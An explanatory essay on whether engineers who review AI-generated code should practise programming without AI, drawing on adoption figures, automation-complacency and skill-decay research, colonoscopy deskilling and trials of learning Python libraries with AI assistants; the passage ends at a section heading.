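# AI-free practice for software engineers who review AI-generated code

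## Why reviewers of AI-written code might practise without AI

Some software engineers set time aside to program without generative AI, a habit called AI-free practice. An AI-free session is a planned period of writing, debugging or reading code without such tools. It may last an hour or a whole day, and some teams have tried weekly or monthly sessions. Programmers have always practised on puzzles or weekend projects, but some now have a new reason to. Many engineers spend more time checking AI-written code than writing their own, and some of them suspect that they learned to spot bad code by writing it. If they are right, an engineer who stops writing code will keep approving changes as before but notice fewer problems in them.

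### How a change gets into a program

Engineers keep any sizeable program in a repository, a shared store of the code and its history. To fix a bug, an engineer edits a copy. When the fix seems to work, she opens a pull request, which proposes adding her changes to the shared version and shows the lines she removed and added. Automated tests then run the new code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. After that, a colleague reads the proposal and decides whether to accept it, correct it or send it back, a step called code review. If he approves, she merges the change, and it eventually reaches customers. If it turns out badly, the team can reverse it, which engineers call a rollback.

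Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, traces code review to 1976, when Fagan formalised code inspection, and says it has been the main check on software quality ever since.

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs tools over several steps to complete a programming task. An engineer describes what she wants, and the agent searches the repository, writes the code and often the tests, runs the tests, fixes what fails and can open the pull request itself. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about these tools, says programmers adopt them in stages. They start by asking a chatbot occasional questions, then let agents write some of their code, and later have agents write more of it than they do. In the newest stage he describes, nobody reads the code.

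AI agents have changed the reviewer's job. When a colleague wrote the change, at least one person understood it before review began. She had chosen each line, perhaps after trying another approach, and could explain her choices. With an agent, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code, and is often the one who asked for it. Reviewers also have far more to read. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that line counts almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Claude now reviews each proposed change there before it merges, but human review has still become a bottleneck.

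### How much code AI writes

The best-known figures for the share of code written by AI come from companies that sell the AI, and nobody outside has audited them. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said that AI generated 75% of all new code at Google in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers had approved it. Anthropic reports that it could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged to production in May 2026 to Claude. It considers this figure conservative because the attribution has gaps and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no human typed. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

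Elsewhere the share looks much lower. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* draws on developers at more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, asks them how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote, so the figure is an average of guesses. The share of pull requests that agents open, which is a different measure, seems to be rising fast. On GitHub, the largest host of shared code, it rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September. Both figures come second-hand from Playtech's *Microsoft spune că inteligența artificială schimbă radical meseria de programator*, a Romanian news story about GitHub's annual report.

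Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported that by October Pichai was calling his own 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code Google touches. If an agent drafts a function and an engineer rewrites half of it, no percentage describes the result very well. Google now looks instead at how many changes its engineers submit and how many it has to roll back. Pichai says that in the four weeks after the launch of Argon, Google's new model, submissions rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that the figures don't establish how much of this is due to AI, or whether it will last. Still, a rollback often means that review missed a fault, so the number of rollbacks is more useful for judging review than the share of code written by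 AI.

### The argument, in three claims

The case for AI-free practice needs all of the following to be true, and each can be false while the others hold.

1. Unaided skill, meaning what an engineer can do with no AI available, declines when engineers stop writing code.
2. Catching faults in review depends on that skill.
3. Short AI-free sessions are enough to keep it.

Engineers may lose little skill when they stop writing code themselves. Someone with twenty years of programming experience might stop for a year and be rusty for only a week when she returns. If so, she wouldn't need practice sessions to preserve her skill.

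An engineer's ability to write code may fade without making her worse at reviewing it. Reading and writing code are different activities, and someone who reviews all day gets plenty of practice at reading. Most of what she forgets may be the spelling of commands, which agents rarely get wrong. She can also run the program and look at the tests without being able to write the program herself.

Engineers' coding skill may fade and their reviews may get worse as a result, but an hour of AI-free practice on a Friday may do almost nothing to help. The hour may be too short. The engineer may spend it on puzzles unlike the code she reviews, or she may get better at writing code but no better at finding other people's mistakes. She could accept everything that advocates of practice say about fading skill and still reasonably decide to write a good part of her real work by hand instead, which takes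 much more than an hour.

### One wrong line

Suppose a company bills its customers in batches, because its payment service accepts at most 100 at a time. An engineer asks an agent for a function that splits up the list, and gets this, in the programming language Python:

```python
def in_batches(customers, size):
    """Split a list of customers into batches of at most `size`."""
    batches = []
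    for start in range(0, len(customers) - 1, size):
        batches.append(customers[start:start + size])
    return batches
```

The loop should step through the position at which each batch starts (0, 100, 200 and so on). With 250 customers, the function correctly returns three batches that include everyone, and with 200 it returns two full ones. An engineer or an agent would probably test those sizes. With 201 customers, the last one needs a third batch, starting at position 200. But Python's `range` stops before its end value, which here is 201 − 1, or 200, so the loop covers only 0 and 100. Customer 201 never gets a bill, and no error message appears. The last customer is also missed when there are 101 or 301, and a single customer gets no batch at all.

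Deleting `- 1` fixes this off-by-one error. The mistake looks careful because the last index in a list of 201 items is 200.

To catch the billing error, a reviewer has to know how `range` treats its end value and think of trying 201, when 200 and 250 both work. Both are part of unaided skill, and she could have learned them years before the billing system existed. Researchers at Anthropic, designing a test for developers, divided coding skill into four parts: debugging (finding and diagnosing errors), reading code, writing it, and understanding the concepts behind a tool. They gave most weight to debugging, reading and concepts, which they considered necessary for overseeing AI-written code, and expected low-level writing, such as remembering the syntax of functions, to matter less as AI tools spread. That seems sensible in general, but the skills overlap. Catching the billing error depends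 on the sort of small detail that people remember because they once typed it wrong.

Engineers can lack a reviewing skill for different reasons. A junior engineer who has always had an agent may never have learned what `range` does, so she still needs to acquire the skill (skill formation). A senior engineer who knew it well in 2022 but would now miss a mistake in its use has lost the skill through lack of use (skill loss). AI-free sessions would train the junior and maintain the senior's skill, but there is no reason to assume that the same session would do both. Evidence that beginners learn less when AI helps them doesn't show that experienced engineers forget.

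Code comprehension is understanding what a particular piece of code does and why. An excellent programmer who joined the company yesterday doesn't have it for the billing system. She may not know that the payment service has a limit of 100, or that no later step checks for customers without bills, while a mediocre programmer who has maintained the system for three years knows both. Comprehension is also the first thing engineers lose when they delegate, that is, when they have the AI produce the whole solution and accept it with little thought. One employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An afternoon of coding exercises without AI wouldn't have helped, because the employee lacked knowledge of their own recent work.

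A reviewer with the necessary skill and background may still approve a change after only a glance because the last forty were fine. This is automation complacency, the tendency to check an automated system less closely because it is usually right. Practising without AI is not an obvious remedy. Smaller changes or more time for each review might help more, and a reviewer who has just confirmed that she can still code could conceivably become more confident without becoming more careful.

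Researchers can measure this by deliberately adding errors like the stray `- 1`, known as seeded faults, to code and counting how many each reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds six of ten has a detection rate of 60%. Researchers can't tell from a low rate alone whether she lacked the skill, didn't understand the system or wasn't really looking.

### Two engineers who disagree

Christian Ekrem (2026), in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*, a post from November, argues that software is the only field in which people expect to stay good at something they have stopped doing. He imagines the guitarist John Scofield giving up the guitar and making his next record by telling others what to play and listening until it sounds right. He also imagines an author who stops writing and instead reads and comments on other people's work, most of it AI-generated, and he would expect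 this author's writing to decline steadily. Ekrem is concerned with what happens to the person, not with how good the code is in the short run. He compares AI to cheat codes in the video game Doom, which are fine for finishing the game but useless for getting good at it. Reviewing everything that Claude produces "won't quite cut it", he writes, and he doubts that people who say they do this are reading half of it.

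All of this is argued by analogy, without data, and the analogies are better evidence that skills fade than they are for the title. An author who only reads and comments will probably write worse, but may not comment worse, because commenting is roughly an editor's job and some good editors write very little. The remark about not reading half the code is fair, but it describes complacency, which can also affect a fully practised engineer. The advice to "Keep practicing!" doesn't include an amount, though Ekrem's reasoning seems to favour writing code as a normal part of the work over a single monthly session.

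In *So I Will Never Write Code Again*, Julien Danjou, who has programmed for 25 years, says that he did not write a line of code after January 2026, although he produced more of it than ever. He now steers, reviews and designs, and he feels relieved. He says that typing, rather than thinking, was his bottleneck. He likens the change to his earlier choice of Python over C, which leaves more of the machine's detail to the programmer, and writes that "The craft moves up a level". He still thinks people should learn to code by hand, much as learning assembly, the language closest to the machine, helps a programmer understand memory even if she never uses it at work.

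In a later post, *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, Danjou more directly challenges the idea that reviewers need to be able to write what they review. He describes moving his company's command-line tool from Python to Rust, which he can roughly follow but cannot write. A model wrote nearly all of the Rust and the tests too, so, as he admits, it was checking its own work. But the old Python program was still running and defined the correct result for every command, so his team could run both versions and compare them. They moved one command at a time, in more than forty pull requests of a few hundred lines each. He thinks the model could have generated the code in a few days, but the job took three weeks to a month because people had to read it.

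Comparing a program's output with an older version's can reveal faults even to a reviewer who can't write the language. It would have worked on the billing function if there had been an older billing program and somebody had tried 201 customers. It works much less well for a new feature, which has no older version to compare with. Danjou says the method suited a small tool with well-defined behaviour and good tests, and that he wouldn't use it blind on a system he couldn't test thoroughly. He doesn't report how many faults got through. He also had 25 years of programming experience, so his case doesn't show how someone without that background would do, or how he will do after five years away from programming.

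Danjou and Ekrem disagree mainly about whether engineers still do the thinking when they no longer type the code. Ekrem thinks engineers come to understand code by working through problems the hard way. Danjou regards the typing as clerical work that got in the way.

The dispute would matter much less if Monperrus is right. He argues that agents can serve every stated purpose of code review more cheaply and at higher volume, and that having agents write code while humans remain the mandatory reviewers is a dead end. Danjou reports in another post that agents now review his pull requests. If human review is disappearing, so is the main professional reason for AI-free practice, though engineers may continue it for other reasons. For now, Google still describes its AI-generated code as approved by engineers, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude writes.

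### Which evidence bears on which claim

To find out whether unaided skill declines, researchers have to follow people who already have it over months or years and test them without AI. Earlier research on automation in other occupations is relevant, though programming may not be similar enough for the findings to apply. Records of engineers' work cover long periods but mostly show what people produce with AI available. Experiments in which volunteers learn something new for an hour or two, with or without AI, provide evidence about how skills form but little about how they are lost. They also provide evidence about comprehension if they test volunteers on the code they have just produced.

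Review experiments with deliberately inserted faults could test whether catching faults depends on being able to code without AI. Ideally, they would also measure what each reviewer can do without AI. Even then, the reviewers who write the best code will often have the most reviewing experience, so researchers would need to separate the effects of the two carefully.

Only a trial could settle whether short AI-free sessions are enough. It would assign some engineers to hold them and others not, then compare the groups' detection rates some months later. No such trial appears to exist. The evidence so far is surveys of what engineers believe is happening to their skills, and accounts by people who have tried no-AI sessions, who can say whether they felt sharper and whether they kept to the rules. If engineers used AI in a session or trial condition that forbids it, they would miss part of the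 practice, and even a useful session would look worthless.

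## What earlier automation research found about lost skills and monitoring

In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and other psychologists at the Catholic University of America in Washington studied people monitoring a machine that was usually right. The participants soon monitored it poorly, and one remedy the psychologists tried was having them do the work themselves for a few minutes. This is the closest thing to an AI-free session in the older research, but it worked for a different reason from the one most engineers have in mind when they set aside a day to code by hand.

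### Ten minutes of manual control

The volunteers did three jobs at once on a computer that imitated parts of a cockpit. They steadied a drifting marker (a stand-in for steering), managed the fuel, and monitored the engine. A program did most of the engine monitoring, but the researchers had set it to miss some malfunctions, which the volunteers had to catch.

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collected the group's early results for the US Navy. Twelve people who weren't pilots caught over 75% of malfunctions when they watched the engine themselves, but only about 32% when a program watched it and they served as backup. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots also caught fewer malfunctions as backup, about 55% compared with about 70%.

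The volunteers could not have forgotten how to read a gauge in 20 minutes. They still had the skill but were using it less, probably because they were busy with steering and fuel and the program seemed to be taking care of the engine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, similarly explains that people become complacent when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

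Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a period of manual work would improve monitoring. Volunteers did the three jobs over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring from the program for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been missing too many failures took over. A control group left the program in charge throughout. Everyone monitored poorly for the first 40 minutes. After the manual block, the first two groups caught significantly more of the program's failures than the control group.

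The percentages come from Morrison's collection, which includes two papers on what appears to be the same experiment. In one, 18 non-pilots caught about 35% of failures in the first 40 minutes, and the two groups given the manual block averaged about 62% afterwards. The other paper describes four sessions instead of three, so the two may cover slightly different runs. In that paper, these groups caught about 60% of failures in the first ten minutes after the manual block, compared with roughly 30% for the control group. Pilots also improved.

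The gap between the groups shrank over the remaining hour or so of the experiment. When the researchers handed the engine back to people a second time, about half an hour after the first, detection stayed above its starting level. They suggested that repeated manual blocks could keep people alert indefinitely. That is a lot to conclude from a two-hour experiment, but the basic effect is large and the researchers found it in more than one group of people.

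The timing of the manual work seems to matter as well. In *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn later gave 24 pilots a simulated hour with a busy start, a quiet middle and a busy end. Eight of them took over the engine display during the quiet part and had help with steering during the busy parts. They caught significantly more failures than eight pilots who had neither change. The remaining eight had the two changes at the opposite times, with extra manual work when they were busiest, and did no better than the pilots who had neither. The successful group still had steering help at the end of the hour, so the manual block may not fully explain its better monitoring then. Still, an engineer who has to work without AI on the afternoon of a release might benefit as little as the pilots who had extra manual work when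 they were busiest.

### What people forget over months

A two-hour experiment can't address engineers' worry that they will forget how to program over months or years. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned something and then stopped using it. Their performance had declined almost not at all immediately after training, but after more than a year without use it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person by then would perform about as well as someone at the 8th percentile when training ended.

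Physical skills and skills that depend on speed held up better than cognitive skills and skills that depend on accuracy. Finding faults in code is cognitive and depends on accuracy, which is discouraging for reviewers. But the figure of 1.4 applies to people who stopped altogether, often after learning something in a single course of training. An engineer with fifteen years of experience who now reviews all day has practiced far more and still reads code. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer review with 1,344 results from 457 reports, points out that the older reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most with short gaps. The newer review covers skills that involve movement, so it is more relevant to flying than to programming.

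Airline pilots are a better comparison, because they keep working while a machine does much of what they used to do. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, published in 2014, Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation was on. In one condition the autopilot flew. In another the pilots flew by hand but followed the computer's instructions, and in the hardest they had to work out from the instruments where to go. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted how often pilots strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

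The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". This was where he saw the problems that worried him.

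Something similar may hold for programming. An engineer who returns to Python after a year will probably remember most of the syntax. Following a loop in her head and noticing that it stops one batch short is more like keeping track of an aircraft's position without a map, so that skill may have faded more. She could then pass a quick test of whether she can "still code" and yet be worse at the reasoning that code review requires.

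Casner and colleagues didn't test these pilots before they grew used to automation, so the results can't show how much skill anyone lost. Some of the pilots may never have been very good at navigating without the map. The researchers also suggest that keeping the cognitive skills may depend on how actively pilots stay engaged. An engineer could stay engaged without AI-free sessions by reviewing attentively and predicting what each function will do before running it.

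### Colonoscopists without their AI

The study people most naturally cite in arguments about AI comes from medicine. Colonoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

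Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, describes a study at four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using AI late in 2021, then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from before and after the centres introduced AI.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points, according to the HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education site. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower once AI was in use.

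This figure differs from the detection rate in an experiment with seeded faults, because nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had. A lower figure could mean that the doctors missed more adenomas or that the patients had fewer. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a positive finding. The adjustment should account for age, but it can't account for anything the researchers didn't record.

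A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of anything else that changed at the four centres that winter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. According to the media release on Scimex, Budzyń and colleagues also stressed the limits of an observational study. A separate study by Okumura and colleagues provides contrary evidence. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a reassuring signal for doctors who use this kind of AI.

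Even if the AI did cause the drop, it isn't clear that the doctors lost a skill. They had used the system for only a few months, which seems a short time for experienced specialists to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the machine to mark something and kept that habit when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues describe an effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which would cover either explanation.

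Because colonoscopies were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, these doctors never stopped working unaided. If each of them did a fair share of the colonoscopies without AI, they were in effect having regular AI-free sessions, but their unaided results still seem to have got worse. Perhaps they would have fallen further without those cases. The sessions also weren't designed as practice, and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that occasional unaided work is enough by itself to maintain skill.

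### Which effect a weekly no-AI day could use

Taking work back from a machine can help a person in two ways. It can restore her attention within minutes, as it did in the simulator, without teaching her anything. It can also preserve a skill that would otherwise fade over months, and Casner's pilots seem to have needed this for navigation. People who argue for AI-free practice sometimes cite evidence of one benefit to support the other.

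A weekly no-AI day could plausibly preserve skill, but it is unlikely to restore attention for the rest of the week, since the gain in the simulator was already shrinking within an hour or so. These experiments give no reason to expect that an engineer who codes by hand on Friday will review pull requests more carefully the following Wednesday.

To use the attention effect, an engineer would have to interrupt her usual reviewing with short periods of doing the AI's checking job herself. In the simulator, the program watched for malfunctions and the volunteers backed it up, so during the manual block the volunteers watched for malfunctions themselves. The software equivalent is an engineer who normally reads changes after an AI reviewer has checked them, as engineers at Anthropic now do. Every hour or so, she could review one change before seeing the AI's comments. Writing a function by hand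 for ten minutes would also interrupt the monotony, but it is a different task, and the simulator experiments don't show that it would help her find faults in someone else's function.

There is probably a limit to how often she should switch. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, volunteers could turn on automatic steering whenever they wanted, for two minutes at a time, and performance was worse with more switches. The analysis was preliminary, and steering is very different from reviewing code, but most people who have tried to work in ten-minute pieces will probably find the result believable.

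### Cockpits and pull requests

Parts of the comparison with programming hold up well. Like the volunteers, a reviewer of AI-written code backs up a system that is right most of the time while other work competes for her attention. In both cases a fault may produce no warning, as with the billing function that drops customer 201 and the program that missed an engine malfunction.

But pilots have to monitor continuously, because an engine reading can go wrong at any moment and they may miss it if they are looking elsewhere. Code reviewers read text that stays the same, so they can take a break, reread a line or ask a colleague. Some of the decline in the simulator, where the volunteers had to keep up with three tasks at once, may therefore not occur in code review. Experiments would need to measure reviewers' attention during code review to show whether it declines in a similar way.

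The reviewer can also run the code, for example by calling the billing function with 201 customers and counting the batches. The volunteers had no equivalent, since they couldn't replay the last ten minutes with a different engine. Tests make up for only some of the lost attention and skill. The computer does the checking, so it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, but a person still has to think of trying 201 customers.

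Monitoring an engine and reviewing code also take different skills. The volunteers had to notice that something was wrong, which most people can learn to do in a short practice session. A reviewer has to work out what the code should do before she can see that it does something else. Forgetting is therefore a bigger danger for reviewers than it was for the volunteers, and lapses of attention are only part of the problem. Colonoscopy is closer to code review, because spotting an adenoma takes years of experience. But the doctors did the same task with and without the AI, while programmers who review code usually spend their AI-free sessions writing it instead.

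Pilots also practise flying by hand because they have to take over at once if the autopilot fails. Programmers mostly don't have this reason, since a reviewer can usually wait if a coding agent goes down for an afternoon. She needs her unaided skill mainly to decide whether the agent's work is right.

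## Experiments on learning to program with and without AI

Programmers have to keep learning new tools, and several experiments have tested how much they learn when AI helps. The trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) bears most directly on working engineers, because its 52 participants already knew how to program and most did so for a living.

### An hour with an unfamiliar library

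A library is a package of ready-made code that programmers build on. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program starts one job and gets on with others while it waits for the first to finish. A program that fetches 100 customer records one at a time spends most of its time waiting, while an asynchronous one can send all the requests at once and deal with the answers as they arrive. One of Trio's central ideas is the nursery, a block of code that starts several jobs and doesn't end until all of them have finished:

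```python
async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
    nursery.start_soon(print_timer)
    nursery.start_soon(fetch_records)
```

Newcomers to Trio make predictable mistakes. Writing `fetch_records()` with brackets, as they usually would in Python, causes an error because Trio needs the function itself, not a call to it. If they leave out `await` before `trio.sleep(2)`, the program doesn't pause for two seconds, and Python prints only a warning.

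None of the participants had used Trio, but all wrote Python at least once a week and had tried AI assistants. After a short warm-up exercise without AI, they had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions explaining the necessary concepts and could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked.

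The participants then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered concepts, reading code and debugging. One question was about what happens to a job when a job it started fails. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because a programmer can fix syntax errors with a quick search. They told participants to finish the tasks as fast as they could, and paid everyone $150 regardless of score. In early pilots, up to 35% of the no-AI group had used AI anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

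The AI group did clearly worse on the quiz (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.738 means the average AI user scored at about the 23rd percentile of the no-AI group. The p-value means that a gap this large would occur about one time in a hundred if AI made no difference.

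The trial was too small to measure the effect precisely. With 26 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for d runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. The last pilot, with 20 people, had produced a d of 1.7, more than twice the final figure. Small trials often overestimate effects, so the researchers had planned the main trial around an effect half as big as the pilot's.

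The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The trial was too small to show that AI doesn't save programmers time. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Some AI users spent up to 11 minutes in total on their questions to the AI, which an engineer who knew what she wanted wouldn't need to do.

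### Why debugging may have suffered most

The two groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on the code-reading questions. This is the most worrying detail in the paper for reviewers, but Shen and Tamkin did not include the analysis in their preregistered plan. One type of question had to show the largest gap, and with so few questions of each type, another trial might well find the largest gap on a different type.

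A plausible explanation is that participants without AI learned more because they had more errors to fix. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median AI user ran into one. Ten of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors had AI. Some of the errors in the no-AI group were the Trio mistakes described above, such as the missing `await`, and the quiz covered the same concepts. Someone who has just spent five minutes finding out why her timer won't pause will probably recognise the problem in a quiz question. Nobody varied the number of errors on purpose, so the explanation remains a guess.

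Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between AI users who pasted in the assistant's code and those who typed it out themselves. The typists took about as long as people working without AI. The pasting and typing groups had only nine people each, but the result suggests that retyping an agent's code may not keep engineers in practice, since it takes time without requiring them to solve anything.

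### Where the 17% comes from

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the average quiz score was 4.15 points lower with AI, out of 27, a difference of 15.4 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin write that AI use lowered the score by 17%, and later papers repeat that figure. For example, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites "a 17% reduction".

The 17% figure isn't a relative decline either, since a drop of 15.4 percentage points from an average in the mid-sixties is a fall of nearly a quarter. Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen held a fellowship, published a summary that gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 points. The chart in the same summary puts the no-AI average at about 65%, which fits the 15.4-point drop better. Neither the paper nor the summary explains the mismatch. The safest conclusion is that the AI group scored about 15 to 17 percentage points lower, or roughly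 two questions on a 14-question quiz.

The summary also describes the participants as "mostly junior", but they weren't new to programming. Of the 52, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, 19 for four to six years, and four for less than four. Some may well have held junior jobs, since years of coding can include school and university and most participants were between 25 and 35.

This makes the result more relevant to experienced engineers. The no-AI group scored higher on average at every level of experience, although the least experienced level had only two people in each group. A programmer with ten years of Python who is new to Trio still has to learn it, and engineers who move between projects have to learn an unfamiliar library several times a year.

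### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns by what they asked the AI and how much they worked out themselves.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Had the AI fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked a question or two, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
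| AI delegation | Asked only for code and handed it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Took the AI's code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The six groups include only 24 of the 26 AI users. One person's recording was missing, and the paper doesn't explain the other omission. Weighting each group's score by its size gives an average of 51%, very close to the 50% that Anthropic reports for the AI group, which suggests that the table represents the whole group. The AI group's average therefore combines 12 people who averaged about 33% with 12 who averaged about 69%.

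The 69% is slightly above the average of the people who worked without AI. This doesn't establish that AI does no harm when used thoughtfully, though that may be true, because the table compares the better half of the AI group with the whole no-AI group. The better half of the no-AI group must also have scored above its own group's average, probably by a lot.

The participants also chose how to use the assistant, and their choices probably depended on what they already knew. Of the 52, 38 had used asyncio, Python's more common tool for asynchronous programming. Someone who knew asyncio well might ask a couple of questions about how Trio differs, write the code herself and do well on the quiz. Someone who was lost might paste one error after another into the chat and do badly. The debugging group's 24% may therefore only reflect who was struggling, and may not be evidence that debugging with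 AI teaches people less.

The groups are also tiny. The gap of 4.15 points and the d of 0.738 imply that individual scores typically varied by about 21 percentage points around the average. With that much variation, the average of two people can easily be off by 15 percentage points and the average of four by 10, so the order within the top three or the bottom three means very little. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link between the patterns and the scores. To establish one, researchers would have to assign people to the patterns at random, for example by giving some an assistant that provides explanations but no code.

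### What an AI-free Friday can and can't borrow from the trial

The no-AI group in effect had a 35-minute AI-free session, and its members knew more about Trio afterward than the people who had used AI. This supports working without AI when learning something new. But the trial compared two ways of doing the same task, so it doesn't show that adding such a session would help an engineer who uses AI for the rest of the week.

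The trial tested people learning Trio, which none of them could use beforehand, so the results don't show whether a senior engineer's existing Python skills are declining. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether those who worked by hand still knew more a month later.

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment only answered questions in a chat window. With a coding agent, an engineer can describe the job in a sentence and never look at the library. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, though they didn't test this. I think most engineers who have used an agent on an unfamiliar codebase would agree with them. Engineers may also have less need to know libraries like Trio in the future.

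Finally, the debugging questions covered mistakes in short pieces of code, on ideas that people had first seen minutes earlier. A reviewer gets no such preparation and doesn't know whether the code contains a mistake. A programmer who scores 67% on the Trio quiz would presumably review Trio code better than one who scores 50%, but no one in the trial reviewed code, and the researchers didn't measure whether people could find faults in the code that the assistant had written for them.

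### Students who did no worse with AI

Several early trials with students found no harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) summarise a 2023 trial in which Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Those who had OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, did far better during the training. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the two groups scored almost the same (61% with Codex, 63% without). A week later, the Codex group did somewhat better at modifying code, though the difference was marginal.

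Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, ran two laboratory experiments with students in Germany, nearly all of them new to Python. The students took a test of 20 programming questions, spent exactly 45 minutes on a course of 24 short lessons with exercises, and then took a similar test of the same length. Half had access to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), but only during the lessons.

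| Experiment | Students | Extra questions solved after the lessons, with ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste blocked | 107 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Copy and paste allowed | 69 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

The ChatGPT group improved slightly more both times, but neither difference was statistically significant. The model is now long out of date, but it could already solve every exercise in the course, so students could have had it do all the work.

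In the first experiment, the laboratory's software blocked copy and paste, which the researchers hadn't intended and noticed only once the students were at work. When they allowed it three weeks later, students sent an average of 7.7 messages instead of 4.5, and most of the extra messages asked for solutions. The share of messages asking for solutions rose from 42% to 64%. In the second experiment, 42% of the requests for a solution came from students who hadn't yet tried the exercise.

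Students who could paste got through more exercises but seemed to understand each topic less. The second finding is less certain because the researchers estimated understanding by comparing students who had completed the same number of exercises. A student who reached exercise 18 by pasting in answers was probably a weaker programmer than one who typed everything, so she might have done worse on the final test anyway. The researchers adjusted for the first test, which helps but can't capture every difference. Across all students, pasting made no detectable difference to the final test.

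Lehmann and colleagues also found that students who had ChatGPT overestimated how much they had learned. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were more realistic. Those with AI reported learning less, and one wrote that the assistant had made them "lazy".

The evidence of harm from that period mostly comes from classrooms where nobody controlled who used AI. Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 graduate students on two Python courses in the Netherlands in 2023. Students whose homework resembled ChatGPT's answers got lower marks on later questions. The researchers also found lower marks when they used ChatGPT's outages to isolate the effect of having it available. But students could still use ChatGPT on those later questions, so the marks don't measure unaided skill. The researchers also couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, only whose code resembled its output. *The Impact of Large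 Language Models on Programming Education and Student Learning* (Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič, 2024) followed 32 undergraduates learning React for ten weeks. Students who used language models more got worse results, but those who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often.

### Students who remembered less

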